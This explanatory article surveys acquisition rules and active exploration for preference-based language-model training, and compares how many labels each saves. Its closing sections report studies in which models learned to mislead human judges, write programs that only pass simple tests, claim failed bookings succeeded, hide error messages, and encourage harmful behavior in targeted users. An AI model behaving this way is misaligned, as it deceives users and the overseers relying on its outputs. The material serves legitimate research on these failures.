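
The simplest acquisition rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50%, but a reward model can predict 50% for two different reasons.

Suppose ten reward models judge two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair are equally good, and all ten models predict that people will prefer each one half the time. For the second pair, five models predict a 10% preference for the first answer and the other five predict 90%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so uncertainty sampling gives them the same priority.

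Every model gives a label on the first pair the same probability, so the label makes none of them more credible, and the prediction stays at 50% however many labels people provide. On the second pair, a single label in favor of the first answer makes the 90% models nine times as credible as the others. The average prediction rises to 82%, and a second label for the same answer raises it to 89%.

The first pair has only label uncertainty, while the second also has epistemic uncertainty. A standard way to separate them uses the entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. The expected information from a label is

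H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

The difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes this rule as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

### Disagreement and missing features

A simpler measure of disagreement is the variance, across the reward models r₁, r₂ and so on, of their predicted preferences

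σ(rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂)).

The variance is 0 for the first pair above and 0.16 for the second. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used this kind of rule to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. According to Gleave and Irving, the rule reduced the feedback needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

Other rules need only one reward model. They assume that the reward is linear in a set of features and look for differences between responses that past comparisons did not cover. As before, ψ is the difference between the features of two responses. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, score a pair by

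√(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ.

The sum covers past comparisons, and p is the predicted preference in each. This is almost the same uncertainty measure that DEPO adds to its exploration bonus. Das and colleagues find the most uncertain pair for each prompt, then ask people to label the most uncertain of those pairs.

Choosing prompts at random can provably fail. In one construction, each of many prompts has two answers. The answers differ in the same feature for every prompt but one, where they differ mainly in another feature. With 1,000 prompts and 50 random queries, there is a 95% chance that nobody labels the odd prompt. The fitted reward then usually depends on the first feature alone and ranks the odd prompt's answers in the wrong order. The active rule would reach the odd prompt by its second query, because that prompt differs from anything already in the data.

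This failure counts as severe only because Das and colleagues measure the shortfall on the worst prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the mistake lowers the reward by 6.9 units on the odd prompt but by an average of only 0.007 across all prompts. Their guarantee for the active rule also concerns the worst prompt, where the shortfall shrinks as 1/√T after T labels.

In practice, people label comparisons in batches, and scoring each pair separately can fill a batch with near copies of one question. Shen and colleagues instead score the batch as a whole by its Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely the labels would determine the reward:

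F = Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, summed over the pairs in the batch.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a predicted preference of 50%, 0.09 for 90% and about 0.01 for 99%. A comparison therefore adds the most information when its responses have very different features but similar rewards. Shen and colleagues compare a pair in which one response is much better to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

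Their rule, D-optimal design, picks the batch that gives F the largest determinant, which favors variety. Suppose there are two features, every prediction is 50%, and F starts with 0.1 on its diagonal to represent prior knowledge. If two pairs both differ by 1 in the same feature, the determinant is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, but if each pair differs by 1 in a different feature, it is 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12.

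A neural network's reward is not linear in any fixed features, but its last layer is linear in that layer's inputs. Shen and colleagues therefore use these inputs as features, treating them as fixed when they choose pairs, and then retrain the whole reward model on the new labels.

### Settling which answer is better

A pair can be very uncertain without leaving any doubt about which answer is better. If the estimated difference in reward is 3 ± 2, the true difference could be anything from 1 to 5, but the first answer is better in every case. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that labels on such a pair are largely wasted if the goal is to rank answers correctly. Their greedy rule scores each pair by

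(half the width of the range) − |estimated difference|.

The score is positive only if the range includes zero. It is −1 for the pair above, but 0.6 for a pair with an estimated difference of 0.4 ± 1.

When most pairs are easy, the greedy rule can require far fewer labels than a rule based only on width. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Under the width-only rule, people keep labeling all 100 pairs until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels. The greedy rule drops each easy pair once its range excludes zero, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

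Zhao and Jun also analyze a more elaborate algorithm that plans its queries in rounds. Its number of labels depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The main term is

ρ* = min over query plans of { max over pairs of ψᵀH⁻¹ψ / (true reward difference)² },

where a query plan is a set of proportions in which to label the pairs, and H is now the average of p(1 − p)ψψᵀ under that plan. They prove that this term is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method that must rank every pair correctly. The factor is about 0.6 if no reward difference exceeds 1, but about 19 if differences can reach 5. The algorithm also has to collect a second set of labels on the pairs it chose, because its confidence ranges are valid only if earlier labels did not influence the choice of pairs.

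A drawback of counting correct rankings is that it treats all mistakes as equally serious. If two answers differ in reward by 0.01, people prefer the better one 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 150,000 labels to identify it. Picking the wrong one would lower the reward by only 0.01. The theory excludes exact ties. If there were one, the greedy rule would waste the rest of its labeling budget on it after settling every other pair.

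### Large and small margins

Rules for DPO often use its implicit reward, written r̂ here. Muldrew and colleagues choose comparisons in two steps. They first keep the prompts with the highest predictive entropy, which they estimate from eight sampled responses as

−(1/8) Σ log π(yₙ | x).

This entropy measures how varied the model's responses are, not how uncertain their rewards are. The log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so prompts that lead to long answers also tend to score higher. Muldrew and colleagues pick the pairs from the remaining prompts with the largest margin, |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|.

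One rule selects the pairs on which the model is most confident, whereas uncertainty sampling selects those on which it is least confident. The aim is to find confident mistakes, because DPO weights each update by the probability the model had given to the rejected answer winning. With an implicit reward margin of 2, the weight is 0.88 if people disagree with the model and 0.12 if they agree. But if the model's confidence is justified, people disagree only 12% of the time, so the average weight is 0.21, compared with 0.5 for an evenly matched pair. The rule therefore depends on the model being overconfident. Muldrew and colleagues did find many confident mistakes among the pairs it selected.

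*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses the same margin in the opposite way. Its method, ADPO, requests a human label only if the margin is below a threshold, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. (The published formula reverses the two cases, but the paper's text and label counts fit this version.) With the paper's threshold of 1.5, ADPO requests a label when the predicted preference is between 18% and 82%. People therefore label every predicted tie but never correct the model's confident mistakes.

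Ji and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons and averaged its scores on six benchmarks:

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Small margins only, other pairs skipped | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO did slightly better than DPO with about half the labels, but this is weak evidence that its choice of questions helped. Ordinary DPO lost almost nothing when it stopped after 35,700 labels. Selecting pairs with small margins, without training on the model's own predictions, did no better than stopping DPO early, so ADPO's advantage came from training on those predictions. ADPO did worse than DPO on three of the six benchmarks, including mathematics.

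The rules can all disagree about the same pool. In this example, the ranges show the uncertainty in each difference in reward:

| Difference in reward | Predicted preference for the first answer | Rules that pick this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ± 0.1 | 48% to 52% | Uncertainty sampling, smallest margin |
| 0.4 ± 1 | 35% to 80% | Ensemble disagreement, Fisher information, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule |
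| 3 ± 2 | 73% to 99% | Widest range (Das and colleagues) |
| 5 ± 1 | 98% to nearly 100% | Largest margin (Muldrew and colleagues) |

### Informative and optimistic queries

None of these scores depends on how good the answers are. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 0.8 ± 0.1 and 0.75 ± 0.1, and two poor ones both have rewards of 0.2 ± 0.3. The difference between the poor answers is more uncertain, at about ± 0.42 compared with ± 0.14, so most of the rules above would select the poor pair for people to compare. An optimistic method reduces uncertainty only where the reward may be high, so it would skip the poor pair, whose rewards reach only 0.5 at the upper end of their range.

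Which rule is better depends on what the labels are for. Comparisons of poor answers are useful if the reward model has to rank all kinds of answers, as Zhao and Jun intend, or if training might later move the policy towards a poor answer that the reward model overrates. If the only goal is to find the best answer, labeling these comparisons is mostly wasted effort.

Thompson sampling is closer to optimism. It picks one reward model at random from an ensemble and queries people about the response that this model scores highest, so a response can be selected even if only one model in the ensemble ranks it first.

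The theoretical version of Ji and colleagues' method chooses responses and decides whether to request a label in separate steps. It draws one response at random and picks the other optimistically, by adding an uncertainty bonus to its estimated advantage. It then requests a label only if the uncertainty √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) exceeds a threshold, where V sums ψψᵀ over past queries. If every inferior response is at least Δ worse than the best, the total number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ² for d features, however long training runs. Setting the threshold requires knowing Δ, so in practice several values have to be tried.

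### Comparisons with random selection

An acquisition rule is worth using only if it beats random selection, which needs no extra computation and covers the pool evenly. In an early test with language models, Gleave and Irving compared uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling with random selection. They trained 417-million-parameter reward models on human comparisons of summaries. Each rule repeatedly picked one comparison from a random 16, up to a total of 4,096. None improved significantly on random selection over five runs.

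To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the data and used it as the labeler, so they knew the true probability of each label. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its actual errors, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspect the ensemble's members were too similar because all of them started from the same pre-trained model. The models in the earlier robot and Atari experiments did not start from a shared pre-trained model.

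Muldrew and colleagues did find gains, using models with about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as both labeler and judge. On film reviews, the win rate is against the starting model, and on TL;DR summaries it is against summaries written by people:

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
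| TL;DR | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

These are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the gains on film reviews are fairly clear. The first 128 labels brought no advantage, which is expected because the policy equals the reference policy before training. Every implicit reward is then zero, so the margins can't help choose comparisons.

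The result has not held up in newer models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same combination of entropy and margin in online DPO, on four models with up to seven billion parameters. Several reward models and versions of GPT-5 provided the labels. The rule had no consistent advantage in win rate over random selection, and random selection had a higher win rate when GPT-5-mini was the labeler on a harmlessness task. They suggest that responses from a capable current policy are already informative, so a random sample of them is good enough.

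Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random selection, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the labelers. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Rules that measure uncertainty in a model's features have done better. Das and colleagues report that their reward model for film reviews was more accurate when trained on 5% of the data than one trained on a randomly chosen 40%. In a dialogue test, the policy trained with active selection beat the one trained with random selection 60% of the time. But the researchers had added pairs of similar quality to the dialogue pool to make selection matter.

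Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on helpfulness and harmlessness data, using responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters and labels from another reward model. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the most accurate rankings of new responses and were the most stable. They outperformed methods including the one Muldrew and colleagues use, which chooses the largest margin. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped, as did allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts.

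Zhao and Jun used human labels from a similar dataset and averaged their results over 50 runs. Their greedy rule predicted people's choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved more slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The greedy rule also did best on average when the reward models picked the best of eight new responses, although some differences were within the margin of error.

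These feature-based results mostly concern the reward model, and only Das and colleagues went on to train a policy with it. Zhao and Jun, like Shen and colleagues, kept the underlying language model fixed, which suits rules that assume fixed features. Zhao and Jun also leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy trained on it. The negative result from Oh and colleagues concerns trained policies, but it covers only one rule, which does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

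Oh and colleagues also object that each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. This objection is strong when an AI model provides the labels within seconds, but much weaker when each label takes a person five minutes.

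## How many labels active exploration saves

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the result of offline training on 200,000. Crowd workers earned 25 cents per comparison in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing preference training with simulated labelers. At that rate, the labels would cost less than $5,000 instead of $50,000.

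### Querying and training in one loop

The system starts from Gemma, an open Google model, in a version with nine billion parameters that has already had supervised fine-tuning. It takes prompts in batches of 64 and repeats four steps:

1. Sample sixteen responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Choose one pair of responses per prompt and request a label.
3. Update the reward model on the new labels.
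4. Update the policy against the new reward model.

The reward model ends in heads, small networks that each turn the model's internal representation of a response into a score. One head supplies the reward for policy training, and another 100 form an ensemble that measures uncertainty. Each ensemble head adds the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Where labels are plentiful, the learning networks compensate for the random ones, so the heads agree. On unfamiliar responses, the random networks still make the scores differ. This design addresses a weakness Gleave and Irving suspected in their own ensemble, that its members were too similar. The ensemble makes the model less than 5% larger.

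Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. The system queries the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the 100 heads, which is the ensemble disagreement rule from the previous section. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would show only which wording someone likes. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral".

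### A small constant against collapse

Online training can improve a policy for a while and then ruin it. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues changed the policy update, which pushes each response's log-probability up or down with strength

p − ½ + ε.

Here p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the other one in its pair, and ε is a small positive constant. Suppose p is 0.7 for the better response and 0.3 for the worse one. Without ε, the update pushes the better response up and the worse one down, each with strength 0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the strengths are 0.25 up and 0.15 down. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions.

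Without the constant, the win rate rose and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the constant works. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of other text, including nonsense, while the constant favors text that the policy already writes. The bonuses in XPO and SELM, by contrast, push the policy away from earlier responses. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the only deliberate exploration is in the choice of queries.

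### Separating online training from query choice

The experiment compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of responses | Training schedule | Pair sent for labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | From scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Small update every 64 labels | Random |
| Exploring | Current policy | Small update every 64 labels | Most disagreement |

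The tenfold saving compares the first row with the last, so it combines the effects of online training and query choice. The last two rows nearly isolate the effect of query choice. They also differ in the shape of the reward head, but the more complex head did not help the other algorithms. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, periodic and plain online training both helped but did not perform as well as the exploring version. Online training and query choice therefore both contribute, but Asghari and colleagues give a multiple only for the two together.

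We can learn little about the headline comparison from the periodic algorithm, because at 20,000 labels it still draws its responses from the starting model. Up to that point, it is the same as offline training.

Part of the advantage of online training may also come from getting more training out of each label, rather than from fresh responses. For every 64 labels, the online algorithm updates the policy on 512 ordered pairs, three quarters of which contrast responses that the reward model scores high and low. The offline algorithm uses 128 ordered pairs, drawn at random, and lacks the constant ε. An offline run with the same policy updates would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

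### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion labels offline. They fitted the win rate against the starting model, as a function of the number of labels n, with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

using separate constants a and b for each algorithm. The curve passes through 50%, which means no improvement, at n = a, and approaches 100% as n grows. The constant b determines how fast the remaining gap closes.

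If two such curves are set equal, the number of offline labels that matches n exploring labels is proportional to n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. The projection matches 20,000 exploring labels with 200,000 offline labels, and a million with a billion, which requires a ratio of about 2.2. At that ratio, matching a tenfold increase in exploring labels takes a 150-fold increase in offline labels. A small error in the fitted slopes changes the projected gain a great deal. If matching took only a 100-fold increase, the projected gain at a million labels would be 500 instead of 1,000, and with a 30-fold increase it would be about 65.

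The projection also extends far beyond the data, since the training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each and a billion labels is 5,000 times that. The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about the shape of two curves. The formula allows win rates up to 100%, although a model of fixed size probably has a lower ceiling. If the exploring algorithm levels off early, the gain will be smaller than projected. If the offline algorithm levels off at a lower win rate than the exploring one, no number of offline labels will close the gap, and the saving can't be expressed as a multiple.

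### Earlier systems

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, isolates the effect of query choice better. It kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model, so online policy training cannot explain its gains. The reward model had ten heads to estimate uncertainty. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the system answered with the one that had the highest estimated reward. The best rule for choosing queries was double Thompson sampling, which picks two heads at random, takes the response that each one scores highest, and requests a label for that pair. With about a tenth of the labels, it matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

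In that comparison, the disagreement rule that the 2026 system uses started well but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, probably because it kept selecting poor responses for labeling. A policy that improves during training produces fewer poor responses, which may be why the rule works better in the newer system. Asghari and colleagues do not report testing double Thompson sampling in that system.

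All the win rates leveled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the small size of the reward heads. The fixed policy also limited improvement. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduced a similar system, which stopped improving once its reward model had settled, while versions that also trained the policy kept improving.

The paper's own method, SEA, picks one head at random and, from several responses by the current policy, takes the one that head scores highest. How it chooses the second response depends on who provides the label. Users of a live chatbot should see two good answers, so SEA draws another head and takes the response that head scores highest. Paid annotators can also read poor answers, so for them SEA picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. In tests, the rule for users produced the best responses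 during training, but the rule for annotators led to the best final policy. Picking the most uncertain pair regardless of quality came second for the final policy and last for the responses shown during training.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared SEA with online DPO on random pairs by training Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels. Both methods train online, so this saving excludes any gain from switching from offline to online training. The saving does include the effect of extra labels that SEA gets from its own reward models, which are not counted in its total. In an ablation with the smallest model, active selection helped without these extra labels, and adding them helped further.

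In the same setup, XPO did slightly better than online DPO at one billion parameters but fell behind it in the larger models. The rule from Muldrew and colleagues saved many labels at one billion parameters and almost none at 6.9 billion. SEA kept its advantage at every size.

Active exploration can also reduce the number of labels needed to build a dataset for later use. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose pairs from the responses of 30 open models and had an AI judge label them. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as a sixth of the data. The two best rules selected pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and both outperformed double Thompson sampling and a rule that selects for the greatest uncertainty. No single acquisition rule performed best across these studies.

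### Simulated labelers

None of these four savings was measured with new labels from people. In the 2026 experiment, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human choices. It scored both responses and randomly picked the preferred one according to the Bradley–Terry probability. The same simulator then calculated the win rates on 1,000 new prompts, so a policy that learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator would have earned a higher win rate for doing so.

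The simulator reproduces random label error. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, built on an earlier Gemini Pro model, two labels on the same pair agreed about 62% of the time, as they would if people split roughly 75 to 25. That version also predicted 75.5% of human choices in a test set of helpfulness comparisons. But the experiments treat the simulator's score as the truth, so they cannot include systematic misjudgment. They also guarantee that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the trained reward model assumes too.

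A simulated labeler that is too consistent can hide reward overoptimization that real labels would cause. *AlpacaFarm* flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the simulated labels and then used best-of-n sampling. Overoptimization appeared only once the rate reached 25%.

In their main experiments, Liu, Chen and colleagues used a reward model as the labeler, and it always chose the response it scored higher. When they replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, the results became noisier and some rankings reversed. XPO finished ahead of online DPO, while the Muldrew rule learned quickly at first but ended up behind. SEA still did best, which is some evidence that its advantage does not depend on one labeler.

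### Labels from people

Tests with human labels show smaller savings, or none. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. Its method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. Melo and colleagues attribute earlier failures partly to batches full of near duplicates, so their method adds a bonus for prompts whose internal features in the language model are far from those of prompts already chosen.

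For comparison, the table converts each result into a multiple, where 2 means that active selection needed half the labels:

| Study | Source of labels | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator | Offline training | More than 10 |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulator | Random pairs, fixed policy | About 10 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | Standard datasets | Up to 6 |
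| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Reward model | Online DPO | 2 to 5 |
| Melo and colleagues | People | Random selection | 1.5 and 3.1 |
| Gleave and Irving | People | Random selection | None |

The top and bottom of the table differ in more than the source of the labels. Melo and colleagues, like Gleave and Irving, replayed comparisons that people had already made and measured how well a model predicted those choices, rather than how good a trained policy became. Gleave and Irving point out that replaying can underestimate the benefit of active selection, because the algorithm cannot create a more informative pair than the ones in the pool. The DeepMind system instead chooses from 120 new pairs for every prompt.

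Active selection has also given disappointing results with human labels outside language model training. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports gains from active selection on many simulated control tasks when a program supplied consistent labels. With crowd-sourced human labels, no active method beat its random counterpart. The method assumes a single labeler, so disagreement within the crowd may explain this. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, none of four acquisition rules reliably beat random selection, whether people or language models supplied the labels. Human labeling therefore cannot fully explain such failures. An experiment that ran the DeepMind system with paid annotators, once with random pairs and once with pairs the system chose, would measure how much of the saving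 remains with human labels.

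## Whether exploration sends people outputs they misjudge

Active exploration saves labels only if people can judge the responses it brings them. A simple argument suggests that they often cannot:

1. Exploration bonuses and uncertainty-based queries favor unfamiliar responses.
2. People judge unfamiliar responses less accurately than familiar ones.
3. Training treats labels as correct apart from random error, so it rewards the responses that people wrongly prefer.

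### Random label error and systematic misjudgment

How much labeling mistakes harm training depends on their pattern. Suppose people prefer the better of two answers 70% of the time, but one label in five is flipped at random, for example because someone clicks the wrong button. The better answer then wins 62% of comparisons. Training still ranks it first, but estimates its advantage in log-odds at 0.49 instead of 0.85. Distinguishing the preference from an even split also takes about 2.8 times as many labels. In general, random flips at rate ε multiply the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)².

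When the dataset is fixed, random label errors can noticeably lower accuracy. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered DPO's test accuracy from 64% to 58% on one dataset and from 68% to 64% on another. Collecting more labels would gradually make up for random flips, even if the new labels had the same error rate.

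Suppose that people prefer the worse answer 70% of the time, perhaps because it is better written. The reward difference that best fits their choices is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favor of the worse answer. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by exp(0.85/0.1), which is about 4,800. Even if the reference policy produced one worse answer for every 1,000 better ones, the trained policy would produce the worse answer 83% of the time.

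As with the polished but inaccurate answer discussed earlier, more labels remove the epistemic uncertainty without correcting the error. With enough labels, optimistic, pessimistic and ordinary training all favor the worse answer, and an uncertainty-based acquisition rule stops selecting the pair for labeling. New data therefore confirm a guess that was too favorable, whereas the usual defense of optimism assumes they would soon rule it out.

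### People misled after ordinary training

Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can reflect an ambiguous question or a real difference in values, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels carry no information because the annotator had no preference to report. The clearest evidence of misjudgment therefore comes from tasks with checkable answers.

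Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, a model wrote a program. They trained both models, which had about seven billion parameters each, using PPO without an exploration bonus. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

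They then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgments earned more money. The table compares the models before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
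| Reading, chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. The error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from guessing, which points to systematic misjudgment rather than carelessness. People also spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones.

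When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed rewards therefore caused the problem. But the researchers never trained on people's judgments of the resulting models, so the experiment does not show what would have happened over further rounds of training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did feed judgments back into training, using language models to simulate the users. Each round of training used ratings of the latest policy's replies. The chatbot started from a safety-trained model and discovered new behavior only through random sampling, again without an exploration bonus. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The simulated users could not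 see the errors and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned one.

In a therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It identified these users from their background information and treated the others properly. Accurate ratings from the other 98% did not prevent this, because a policy can respond differently to different prompts. The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would do so. They expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective, but did not test this.

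### Judging behavior that is only partly visible

People can also misjudge a response because they see only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, also without a bonus. They assume that a person forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then compares the average rewards under that belief.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. For illustration, suppose that a visible failure is worth −1, a hidden failure −1.5, and leaving the system untouched 0. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing. An empty log then seems worth −0.15, which is 0.85 better than a visible failure. The person would therefore prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 70% of the time, compared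 with 38% if they knew what had happened.

Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy that looks best to the person. If the truly best policy does not look best, the selected policy has at least one of two faults. The first is that it leads the person to overestimate its results more than the best policy would, for example by hiding errors. The second is that it gives up real reward so that the person underestimates its results less, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants. The theorem also covers DPO.

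The same model gives a reason to expect more mistakes about unfamiliar behavior. People should interpret an empty log based on what the assistant usually does. A 10% estimate may be accurate for assistants that rarely hide errors, but it is much too low for one that has started to hide them every time. If a person knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average, but this is unrealistic.

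### Whether unfamiliar responses are harder to judge

Xie and colleagues, who developed XPO, are more hopeful, arguing that recognizing a good new idea, such as a proof or a program, is usually easier than producing one. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, students approved almost half of the wrong programs after the model was trained, even though they could run the programs and write their own tests. Neither this experiment nor the reading experiment measured how unfamiliar each output was, so other changes in the outputs could explain the mistakes.

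A related question is whether difficult comparisons have worse labels. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured difficulty by how badly those models predicted the comparisons in the other half. Leaving out the most difficult 40% to 50% of comparisons improved DPO on two datasets for all four models tested. Reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% did not help, so they concluded that mislabeling was not the main problem with them and suggested that these comparisons were too difficult for the models. In a test with three model sizes, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

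However, the reversal test could miss many wrong labels. If 30% of the labels on difficult comparisons were wrong, reversing all the labels would make 70% wrong. The test also used the cleaner of the two datasets. Difficult examples did more harm on the other dataset, which is known to contain mislabeled comparisons. All of this training was offline, with no exploration bonus.

It is also unclear how much bonuses expose people to unfamiliar responses. The bonus in XPO's experiments was tiny, and the bonuses that Li and colleagues tested hardly changed how varied the text was.

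Acquisition rules have a more direct effect on what people see. Zhao and Jun look for near-ties because these are the most ambiguous pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agree less when they compare systems of similar quality. Mistakes about real near-ties do little harm, but misjudgment is harmful when the reward model predicts a near-tie and people prefer an answer that is actually much worse.

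### Mistakes that people catch

Passive exploration also finds responses that people misjudge, as experiments by Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues show. A bonus matters most for responses the policy rarely produces. If training collects 20,000 comparisons of two responses each, a misjudged answer that the policy produces once in 1,000 samples will appear about 40 times without a bonus, while one it produces once in a million samples has only a 4% chance of appearing at all. A bonus could make people more likely to see that rarer answer, but it could do the same for an equally rare excellent one.

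Exploration also exposes reward-model errors that people do catch. Suppose the reward model rates a confident but nonsensical answer 0.7 higher than a familiar one. With β = 0.1, offline training would multiply the odds of the nonsensical answer relative to the familiar one by about 1,100. But if people prefer the familiar answer 90% of the time, about 20 direct comparisons would normally reverse the reward model's ranking.

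Correcting these errors can make the remaining ones more important. If people see through eight of ten overrated answers, their labels eliminate those eight, and training can then favor the other two. Wen and colleagues observed a similar pattern in the programs they studied, although the training reward came from simple tests rather than people. After training, incorrect programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious bugs that people check for first.

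### Optimism with biased labels

The theoretical paper *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole argument. Its setting has M sources of labels, such as annotators and AI judges, and K rounds. In each round, every source compares a response from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities can differ from the correct ones by a total of at most ω over all rounds.

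They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. Adding sources reduces √(K/M), which comes from random error, but does not reduce ω.

They also construct a case in which an optimistic algorithm that treats the pooled labels as unbiased has regret of order ω√K, up to a maximum of order K. If K is 10,000, M is 4 and ω is 10, the regret is about 1,000, compared with a minimum of about 50, ignoring constants and logarithms. The biased labels shift the reward estimate, but the algorithm's confidence range allows only for random error. The true preference probabilities can then fall outside the range, and the algorithm's optimism can lead it to favor the wrong response for many rounds.

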